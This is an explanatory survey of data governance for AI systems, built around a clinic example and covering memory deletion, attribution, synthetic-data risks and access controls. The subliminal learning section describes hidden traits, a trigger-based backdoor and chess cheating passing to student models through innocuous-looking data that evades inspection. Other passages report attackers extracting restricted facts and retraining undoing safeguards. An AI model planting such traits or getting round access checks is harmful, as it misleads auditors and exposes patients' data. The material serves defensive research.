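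The researchers used only two invented people and only free accounts, and the companies may have changed their products since July. The researchers' attacks were also fairly basic, so a more skilled attacker might recover more.

### Keeping memories apart

The Spanish guidance deals with several of these problems before anyone asks for a deletion. It offers measures that an organisation can choose according to the risk. An agent's memory can range from a single store, where the agent puts everything and decides for itself what to use, to one that the organisation divides by purpose, case and user. A clinic that divided memory this way could keep the appointment agent's notes away from the billing agent and keep each patient's notes separate.

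The AEPD also recommends setting strict retention periods for different categories of data, expiring unused entries, and letting users switch off long-term memory where the task allows it. It distinguishes switching memory off from telling an agent to ignore what it has stored. An organisation should design the system so that it can search, correct and erase what is in the memory.

Components that serve several purposes need the same care. If one language model handles prompts for appointments, billing and staff matters, its logs can become a detailed record of the same people. The authority suggests that such a component keep almost none of the content and that the organisation log each activity separately. Jarin and colleagues' results suggest that a clinic using an outside provider should test whether deletion works rather than rely on a settings page.

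### Memories that carry their source

A memory system can make deletion easier by recording what each memory was derived from (its provenance). *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) includes provenance in its definition of deletion, which requires removing both the content and all later messages derived from it.

*Stashbird* (2026) describes a system that lists the conversations supporting each stored fact. When a user deletes a conversation, the system removes it from those lists and deletes any fact that has no support left. It also withdraws affected summaries until it has written new ones. This suits a user who wants to delete one conversation, but it would not suit a patient who wants a diagnosis deleted. If the patient had mentioned the diagnosis in two conversations and named only one in the request, the system would keep the diagnosis.

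Ameur and colleagues use encryption, so that nobody has to find the copies at all. Their system, Linera, encrypts every memory. The key for a memory that a model wrote depends on the keys of everything the model saw while writing it:

k = H(k₁, k₂, …, k_m, s).

Here k₁ to k_m are the keys of those earlier items, s is a secret value for the new memory, and H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. To forget Alice's message, the system changes its master key so that it can no longer compute that message's key. Without the message's key, it cannot compute the keys of the summary or the profile either. Copies in old back-ups become unreadable too.

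The researchers tested this against an attacker who had stolen every file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. Giving each memory its own independent key lowered that only to 67, because the keys to the derived memories remained. The attacker recovered none with Linera.

The cost is that the system also forgets memories that had nothing to do with the secret, if the model happened to see the secret while writing them. If users delete a random share p of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about

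(1 − p)^f.

When users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 150 has a 22% chance. In the tests, this rate of deletion destroyed 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it processed four messages at a time. Processing fewer messages at a time also led to better answers. The system can rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages. This gives the clinic another reason to follow the Spanish advice on separation, since an agent that sees fewer unrelated records creates fewer links between them.

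Tracing provenance does not find information that reached the memory independently. *MemLeak* (2026) tested this with agents that store pictures as well as text. Following recorded links reduced leakage of deleted facts from 48.7% to 12.0%. Having a model scan the remaining pictures for related content reduced it to 2.0%, but the model marked about a fifth of those pictures for removal.

Some designs label each memory with its source and a sensitivity score. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a store that also records how much space each item takes in the model's context. When the store exceeds its limit, the software weighs each item's usefulness against its size and sensitivity to decide what to summarise or discard. A mix of several methods scored best in 300 simulated runs. But the simulations concern routine forgetting under a size limit, whereas a patient's deletion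 request covers particular information, however useful it is. The clinic could still use the labels to keep a diagnosis for less time than a preference for morning calls.

None of these designs can delete information that has left the system. Ameur and colleagues list this among the limits that no storage scheme can remove, along with information that the model's weights already contain or that other messages repeat.

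### Erasing, correcting and compensating

The clinic's agent has already emailed two sentences from the patient's record to a neurologist at another hospital. The clinic can erase its sent copy and the neurologist's reply from its own systems, subject to any duty to keep them. It can also tell the hospital about the erasure, as the GDPR generally requires. But the hospital controls its own copy and may have a legal duty to keep it, and even if it deletes the email, the neurologist has already read it.

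Deleting a wrong record doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it. Suppose the agent had confused two patients with the same name, and this patient never had epilepsy. Because of the wrong diagnosis, the agent postponed the patient's knee operation until a neurologist could approve it. Erasing the diagnosis would leave the operation postponed. Someone at the clinic would still have to notice the mistake, tell the surgeon and the neurologist, and book a new date.

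The clinic may not be able to put everything right. If the first free date is six weeks later, the patient spends six more weeks in pain and may lose wages. The clinic can pay compensation, and the GDPR gives people a right to it for damage caused by an infringement, but money doesn't reverse the harm. Software engineers also use "compensation" for an action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a mistaken payment. Xu and colleagues note that such an action can correct records without undoing a disclosure.

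These remedies can interfere with each other. If the clinic erases the incorrect diagnosis at once, it may lose the evidence of why the agent postponed the operation and which other bookings the agent changed. It would do better to trace and correct the consequences before erasing the diagnosis, which is one reason erasure can conflict with keeping logs.

To trace them, the clinic has to know what its agent can affect. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company providing an agent should begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An inventory of stored data would list the patient's record but not the surgeon's calendar.

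It also has to be clear who will act. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. An agent may combine a model, memory and tools from different companies, and the company that holds the relevant logs may not be the one that can reverse the action. The paper calls for research on who should intervene, compensate or put things right at each stage. Here, the clinic can rebook the operation, but it may need the agent's supplier to find out what else went wrong.

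The AEPD advises organisations to consider in advance which of an agent's actions they need to be able to reverse. It suggests that a person approve irreversible actions first, such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. The referral email was one such communication, and a receptionist could still have taken out the two sentences before the agent sent it.

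## Lineage: tracing a model's behaviour to its sources

Suppose the clinic's retrained model drafts a referral for a patient with a sprained wrist and wrongly adds that the patient has epilepsy. A doctor notices and checks the text the model received for this letter. That text doesn't mention epilepsy, so the word must have come from something the model learned in training.

In a database, lineage would establish where such an error came from. If a billing report shows that a patient owes 140 euros, a clerk can trace the figure back to the query that produced it, and then to two appointments at 70 euros each. To confirm the link, the clerk can change one fee, run the query again and see the total change.

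No such query exists for a model. The doctor's question becomes three: which data the clinic and its suppliers trained the model on, which of those data caused this output, and which earlier models helped produce the data. A developer with a perfect list of training files may still not know why the model wrote "epilepsy".

### Which data went in

Assembling a training set is still ordinary data processing, so standard lineage tracking works. The clinic can record which letters it exported and when, who gave permission, and how the letters were cleaned beforehand. It can also keep a fingerprint of every file.

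Public training sets are harder to document because many people handle them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 44 fine-tuning collections containing 1,858 datasets. Legal and AI experts recorded each dataset's source, licence and conditions of use, and built a tool that generates a summary card for any selection of datasets. They found that popular hosting sites often listed the wrong licence for a dataset, or none at all. A developer who trusts the site may use a dataset commercially against its creator's terms, and the error spreads to every collection that includes the dataset.

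An audit like this can correct the label on a dataset, but it cannot establish that a company trained on the dataset, because many developers keep their training data secret. The clinic therefore has complete records of its own letters but has to rely on what its supplier says about the base model's training data.

### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. For one of them this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all of it for phrases from a model's answer:

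1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

A sorted index makes the search fast, much as alphabetical order does in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, searches took about 4.5 seconds on average. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool brought up web pages containing the same words, which a user could open to check.

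Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as support for it. If the clinic's model writes "thank you for seeing this patient", hundreds of letters will match, and the model would still have written the phrase if any one of them had been missing.

An exact search also misses sources that are worded differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables alone stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first for longer passages of code, because each new name interrupted the match.

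### Estimating what caused an output

Training-data attribution is the attempt to work out what a model would have done without a particular training example. The direct method is to retrain the model once for every example, which nobody can afford for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

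I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The symbols mean the following:

- z is a training example, such as one letter, and z′ is the output to explain.
- L is the loss at the model's final weights, which is high when the model finds a text unlikely.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives how fast the loss on z would rise if that weight increased slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradients change as the weights move, averaged over the training set. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
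- ᵀ means that the two lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up, which leaves a single number.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. ∇L(z) measures how the letter z pushed on the weights during training. H⁻¹ converts removing that push into a shift in the weights, and ∇L(z′) converts the shift into a change in the loss on the output z′. With n training examples, removing z raises the loss on z′ by about I/n.

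Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is 2 for the letter and 3 for the output, and H is 4. The influence is 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. If the clinic trained the model on 1,000 letters, leaving this one out would raise the loss on the output by about 0.0015, so the model would be very slightly less likely to produce it.

The formula assumes that training ended at a point where any small change to the weights would increase the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train a network that far, and that its loss may be flat or slope downwards in some directions. H may then have no usable inverse. Researchers can repair the formula, but it then estimates something slightly different from the effect of removing the example.

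H is also too large to use in full. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something much smaller. The simplest method leaves H out and compares the two gradients directly.

Even perfectly calculated scores could mislead the clinic, because each one measures the effect of removing a single letter. If the model learned the same error from 40 letters, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would score near zero even though together they caused the error.

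### Checking the estimates against retrained models

Some methods predict the results of retraining almost perfectly on a small scale. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tests one of these, MAGIC, on a model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. The researchers removed a random 1% or 5% of the examples, retrained the model, and compared its outputs with MAGIC's predictions. The predictions scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. An approximation that needs fewer computing resources reached only 39% of that score when they removed 1% of the examples.

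Tracing behaviour to a single training example is harder. *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model 2,550 times. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained once on all the data and 50 times with one example missing. Estimates from LoGRA, an existing method, had a correlation of about 0.36 with the measured effects of removing an example, which is clearly better than chance but too weak to support blaming a particular document.

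Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on models they trained from scratch. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, or every sentence supporting a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If the second model failed where the first succeeded, the removed sentences had evidently mattered. They then checked whether influence scores for the first model pointed to those sentences.

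For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while BM25 scored 100% just by matching words. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, no method scored above 35%.

Not all of the remaining sentences were mistakes. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, for example Paris without France. Such sentences may still help a model learn the fact. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the models seem to have learned many facts in other ways.

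*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution gets much worse when many documents state the same fact. The researchers taught a model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. With one document per fact, a well-known method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time, but with 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them.

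They traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token a probability p, the usual gradient equals

(1 − p) × the gradient of −log(p / (1 − p)).

Because of the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token, a token predicted with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without the factor, even if it is the word that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document reduces its influence further. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and, for methods that score individual tokens, kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

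They also tested the change on an existing set of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. A bigger fall in accuracy means the method was better at finding documents that mattered. For EK-FAC, one of the strongest methods, the fall grew from 30% to 46%, and for TRAK it grew from 8% to 40% with the new loss alone. A company using the older version of TRAK could have wrongly concluded that the documents hardly mattered.

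Different attribution methods can give very different answers about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An attribution score is better used as a lead that the developer tests by retraining.

The clinic has the resources to do that. If the scores point to 300 letters from an epilepsy service, the clinic can repeat the fine-tuning several times without them and several times without 300 randomly chosen letters, using different random seeds. If false epilepsy diagnoses become rare only in the first set of models, the epilepsy letters as a group caused them.

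### Causes outside the documents

A list of training documents may not contain the cause of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the cause was a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality. The signal was supposed to identify good answers but happened to favour metaphors about creatures.

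That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other personalities. To trace a habit like this, a developer needs a record of how it rewarded the model and which model outputs it fed back into training.

### Data that other models produced

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The teacher's outputs are synthetic data, meaning training data that a program generated. Models also filter web pages, choose between pairs of answers and grade other models' work, so they can shape a training set without writing any of it.

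Synthetic data might not fully solve the clinic's privacy problem. The clinic could have a model write 10,000 letters about invented patients, check that none contains a real name, and fine-tune its next model on them. The lineage record would show no patient data. But if the first model had memorized real letters, pieces of them might reappear in the synthetic ones, where a careful search could catch them. Some of the first model's behaviour might also pass to the new model without leaving a trace in the letters that a search could find.

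### A preference that passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this second possibility in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026 under a different title. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal.
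2. They gave the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them. It produced 30,000 continuations.
3. They discarded any continuation that contained something other than numbers in the requested format, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about the animal.
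5. They asked the student in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

A control student went through the same training on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. As in the original study, students became more likely to name several of the animals their teachers loved. Cloud and colleagues had also used computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and had shown that students could pick up a tendency towards harmful behaviour in the same way.

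The largest effect in the new experiments involved politicians. The control student based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured him.

van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of an animal-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

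*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one explanation of how a teacher's preference reaches the student. At a few places in a sequence, teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens, and hiding those places from the student removes most of the effect. The shared base model probably matters because teacher and student start with identical weights, so the changes that lead the student to choose the teacher's numbers can also give it the teacher's preference. A model with different weights would learn the same numbers through different changes.

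### How far the effect extends

Most evidence suggests that a trait passes from teacher to student only when they share a base model. According to Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original study. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can cross between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In those cases, later work found faint traces of the preference in the text, so at least part of the transfer was not hidden.

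The effect also varies a lot among students that share their teacher's base model. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, it was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, for example when it was the elephant or the dog.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect was a by-product of LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small adapter to add to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the smallest adapter has 8,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. They found that the preference transferred best with medium-sized adapters and not at all when they trained every weight.

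The result also depended on the student's instructions. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them. The untrained model named it in 8.9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that Nief and colleagues' main claim was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every adapter, although small adapters need a higher one. When the rate was tuned for each size, students with the smallest adapters picked up the most from the teacher. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a student with every weight trained. With 500,000 sequences, training every weight also produced a strong preference.

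A favourite animal is harmless, and a one-line instruction can produce it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested more complex traits:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Comparison | Student's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To count letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct before training | 59.8% correct |
| To reply in French when a prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | 0.0% French replies to men's names | 23.5% French replies to women's names |
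| To cheat in a chess game it could not win fairly | Number sequences | Cheated in 10.9% of games before training | Cheated in 58.3% of games |

The French rule is the most worrying result for an auditor. It is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger here was a woman's name, so a tester who never used one would not have found it. But in the French and chess experiments, the student copied the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than text alone. Someone who buys a synthetic dataset usually receives only the text, although the letter-counting student did learn from ordinary text.

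### What inspecting the content misses

Organisations often approve a dataset by inspecting it, for example by searching for names, diagnoses or offensive language. This works when the problem is in the content. The number sequences would pass any such check, since they contain only numbers and a classifier could barely tell them from harmless ones.

Insisting on text that people wrote does not help either. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, in which a biased model writes nothing and only picks the examples from an existing dataset that its bias makes more likely. A student trained on those examples can acquire the bias. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can even pass through the scores a judging model gives to a student's answers, though the researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student's.

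The same dataset can also be safe for one developer and risky for another, as the 3% and 87% results in the cat experiment show. A certificate that describes only the dataset can't account for this difference, and Feng and colleagues conclude that an audit of synthetic data should consider how the developer will train on it.

Some hidden traits can be detected in other ways. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) presents a detector for traits tied to particular words, which scored above 0.99 on the scale where the number classifier scored 0.53. The detector could not detect behaviour that depends on a trigger and sits deeper in the network, and the paper suggests covering that risk with records of where the data came from.

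Testing the student's behaviour also helps, but testing only for the teacher's trait is not enough. In experiments with favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes developed a stronger preference for a similar colour than for its teacher's favourite.

These results don't rule out using synthetic data. The teachers in these experiments had unusually strong preferences, and the effect often failed to appear. But the clinic should record which model generated, selected or graded its training data, and which base model that model came from. It could also reduce the risk by generating its letters with a model from a different family than the one it plans to fine-tune.

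### Which claims the clinic can support

The clinic has different evidence for each thing it might want to tell the doctor, a patient or a regulator:

| Claim | Evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| We fine-tuned the model on these 20,000 letters. | File fingerprints, the training log, and a repeat run that gives the same model | Very well |
| This sentence also appears in these letters. | A text search | Very well, but it does not establish a cause |
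| The epilepsy service's letters caused the false diagnoses. | Repeated training without them, compared with removing random letters | Well, for the letters as a group |
| This one letter caused this error. | An influence score | Poorly, unless retraining confirms it |
| The base model never trained on our patients' data. | The supplier's statement | The clinic cannot check it |
| Our synthetic letters passed on nothing from the model that wrote them. | Content searches and tests of the new model's behaviour | Nobody can currently prove it |

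For claims about its suppliers, the clinic depends on records that only the suppliers can keep. Before buying a base model or a synthetic dataset, it can make it a condition of purchase that the supplier name the models that wrote, filtered and graded the training data. Without those names, the clinic would not know which of its other models share a base with the teacher and so are most likely to pick up its behaviour.

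## Access tiers for data and for models

Suppose the clinic now divides its staff into two groups. Of the 20,000 letters it used for fine-tuning, its six receptionists may read only the 12,000 about bookings. Its four doctors may read all of them, including the 8,000 that discuss diagnoses and treatment. Each letter has an access control list, which names the people or groups who may open it. When a receptionist clicks on a letter, the software checks the list and either opens the letter or refuses.

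An access list protects a medical letter only while the letter stays in the system. A doctor who downloads it can forward it to anyone. Some health databases therefore don't release copies of their most sensitive records. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted research environments such as England's OpenSAFELY, where approved researchers send their code to the data and can take away only checked results, such as a table of averages.

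### One model for two groups of staff

Once the clinic has fine-tuned its model on all 20,000 letters, the access control lists no longer have any effect. Every letter has changed the same weights, so anyone who uses the model draws on whatever it learned from all of them. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) write in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that such training "flattens internal data silos". A receptionist who asks the model to finish a letter to the epilepsy patient might see the diagnosis without looking for it. The model might also paraphrase a restricted letter that it has not memorized word for word.

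This violates the fifth assumption, that controlling who reads an item controls what happens to it. The receptionist never opens a forbidden letter, and the only access check happened months earlier, when an administrator who could read everything started the training run.

The clinic could instruct the model not to discuss diagnoses with receptionists, but Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested access control by instruction in *Permissioned LLMs* and found it ineffective. The clinic could also filter the model's answers, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that a filter cannot determine whether an answer came from letters the user is not allowed to read. If the model writes that the patient should not drive, that statement may come from a restricted letter or be a guess based on the receptionist's question.

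Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a strict rule instead: a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document used to fine-tune it. This leaves the clinic with a choice between more users and more letters:

- A model trained on all 20,000 letters can serve only the four doctors.
- A model trained on the 12,000 booking letters can serve all ten members of staff.

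One way to choose is to multiply each model's number of users by its number of documents and pick the model with the larger result. That gives 80,000 for the doctors' model and 120,000 for the shared one. Finding the best combination is computationally hard when an organisation has many groups and overlapping permissions, so Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data, uses a shortcut that starts from existing access lists. The count is only a crude guide. The shared model scores higher here, but it would not be trained on any referral letters, which are what the doctors most want help with.

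The rule also applies to people outside the organisation who receive the model's output. The neurologist at the other hospital is not allowed to read the clinic's letters, so the fine-tuned model could not write to the neurologist at all. Bhatt and colleagues accept this and would have the system switch to a general-purpose public model, which is a serious drawback for a clinic that fine-tuned a model to write referrals.

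Permissions also change after training. If a patient asks that only one doctor see a certain letter, an administrator can edit the access list in seconds. But the other three doctors would then lose the right to use any model trained on that letter until the clinic retrained the model without it. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to future work.

### Separate weights for each group

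The clinic could keep two models, one for each group. To save storage, it could use a single base model with two adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA trains. Software would check who is asking and switch on the right adapter. No restricted letter would have influenced the weights used to answer a receptionist, so the protection would depend on the software identifying users correctly rather than on the model's behaviour.

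An organisation with more groups has to decide how to serve a user who is allowed to read several kinds of document. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three designs on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The first switches on several adapters at once, the second merges them into one, and the third trains a new adapter on each combination of documents that some user is allowed to read.

The researchers measured how much worse the model answered questions about a subject when they replaced the right adapters with the wrong ones. In a test on factual questions, with users cleared for two of ten subjects, the gap for Llama was 20 percentage points when two adapters ran together, 18 when the researchers merged them, and 59 when they trained one adapter on both subjects. The first two gaps were small because combined adapters interfere with each other, which gave authorised users worse answers, and not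 because restricted knowledge leaked.

The best design is also the most expensive. With n kinds of document there are up to

2ⁿ − 1

combinations to train, which is 1,023 for ten kinds. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer. The clinic needs only two, because its doctors may read everything that its receptionists may. Updates are another cost, and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises per-group adapters for coping badly with them. Its alternative steers the internal representations of a single shared model, and so gives up the separation of weights that makes adapters easy to trust.

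Jayaraman and colleagues also checked whether an auditor could tell from a model's predictions which adapter was on. With one adapter active, the auditor's methods scored above 0.9 on four of the five datasets; guessing would score 0.5. This is good evidence that the switch works, but it also shows how much an adapter reveals about its training documents to anyone who can see its predictions. The clinic would therefore have to guard the adapter as carefully as the letters.

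Larger organisations can apply the same idea during pre-training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. Each data owner trains one expert on its own data, alongside a frozen public expert, and shares only the trained weights. To exclude a dataset for some user, the operator removes the expert trained on it and that expert's entry in the router.

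With seven restricted or simulated-restricted datasets, the average score on a broad set of tests rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. In a smaller comparison with three such datasets, the modular model scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computing budget and 51.5 with about twice that budget. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. The full model runs more slowly than the public one because it uses 20 billion weights for each token instead of 7 billion.

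Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data, which is true of the basic version. However, an optional step tunes the router on public documents that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the restricted ones, so the restricted data could still slightly influence the router after its expert is removed.

An expert in use can also reveal its training text. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents, counting near-copies as successes. They recovered 1.6% from a model trained on those documents, 0.7% from the combined model with the mathematics expert switched on, and 0.1% from a model not trained on them. They recommend training with differential privacy for private data.

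### Checking permissions when documents are retrieved

The clinic can avoid most of this by keeping the 8,000 restricted letters out of the weights and letting the model look them up. The search index stores passages from each letter separately, so each passage can keep the access list of the letter it came from. The software copies the relevant passages into the context when a doctor asks about the epilepsy patient, but not when a receptionist asks the same question. If an administrator changes a list, the next search can follow the new rule without retraining.

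Leakage depends heavily on when the software checks the list. Many systems first fetch the best-matching passages and only then discard those the user may not read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of protections for retrieval systems, reports Namboothiri's finding that this order still exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. The database can instead exclude forbidden passages during the search. Budigi and Sirigiri found that this cut leakage between customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The remedy is the same in both cases, but the starting figures differ so much that the size of the problem evidently depends on the system.

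These results assume that every passage has the right label. Liu and colleagues describe one defence that became vulnerable again when 5–10% of the labels were wrong. Replacing labels with a model's judgement does not obviously help. An AI filter that inferred permissions from users' roles scored 0.89 on a combined measure of accuracy, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93–0.94. Correcting its labels would help the clinic more than buying a more sophisticated filter.

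Checking only the answer is weaker still. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, blocking any run of eight words copied from a protected document stopped the model from copying 20-token passages. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B.

Permission checks also make searching harder. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes two simple designs. With one shared index, much of the computation goes to passages the user isn't allowed to see, and the search can miss relevant passages that the user is allowed to see. With a separate index for each role, searches are quick, but a passage that five roles may read is stored five times. A clinic with ten users could use either design. The paper recommends combining them, with separate sections for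 users with narrow access and a shared, filtered index for those with broad access.

Fine-tuning still has some advantages over retrieval. Bhatt and colleagues cite evidence that it gives a model a firmer grasp of a specialised field, and it can make the model cheaper to run because the model needs less text in its context. The clinic could combine the two by fine-tuning on the 12,000 letters that all its staff may read and retrieving the rest according to each user's permissions. The model would learn the house style from booking letters and get the diagnosis from a passage the doctor already has permission to read. Its referrals might read a little less naturally, and the clinic could judge from a few weeks' drafts whether that matters.

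### When the model is what people get access to

So far the tiers have applied to documents. A developer can also set tiers for the model itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a range from hosted access, where users send requests to a model on the developer's servers, through access for vetted researchers, to open weights that anyone can download. Vetted researchers may use a less restricted hosted version or receive their own copy. The difference is large, because the developer's powers depend mainly on who holds the file:

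| Who holds the weights | Monitoring use | Withdrawing access | Correcting a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | The developer can log and filter every request | It can close an account or switch the model off | It can replace the model for everyone at once |
| Vetted users with their own copies | It relies on users' reports and on inspections | It can end the contract but cannot be sure that every copy is gone | It can send a new version and require users to install it |
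| Anyone | It cannot see private use | It can stop offering the download | It can publish a new version, but the old one still works |

A hosted model resembles a trusted research environment, because users submit questions and receive answers without ever holding the underlying model or data. Hosting gives a developer stronger control in one respect than a database owner usually has, because the developer can check every use of the model. The control is still incomplete, because users keep the answers and can train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

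Once a model's weights are public, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025, quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, and anyone who has it can copy it, change it or pass it on. If the clinic published its letter-writing model and then retrained it without the epilepsy patient's record, everyone who had downloaded the first version would still have that version.

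Open weights also have advantages. O'Brien and colleagues mention transparency, independent research and a wider distribution of power. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers also doesn't have to send patients' data to a supplier. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025. If that gap persists, offering a dangerous ability only through a hosted service delays its spread by about that long, unless the developers of open models hold it back too.

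Training an open model to refuse would not suppress the ability for long. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing protections for open models rarely survive more than a few hundred steps of further training. A developer who wants to publish a model without a certain ability therefore has reason to keep the model from learning it rather than try to remove it afterwards.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of training

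O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking.
2. A small classifier read the documents that remained and decided which to remove.

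Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the word search had found, about 8% of those in the main training stage. They accepted that this would also remove harmless biology.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped any that models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

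The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a topic.

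The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could run it longer at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. The protection therefore depends partly on how hard it is to find the text that the developer left out.

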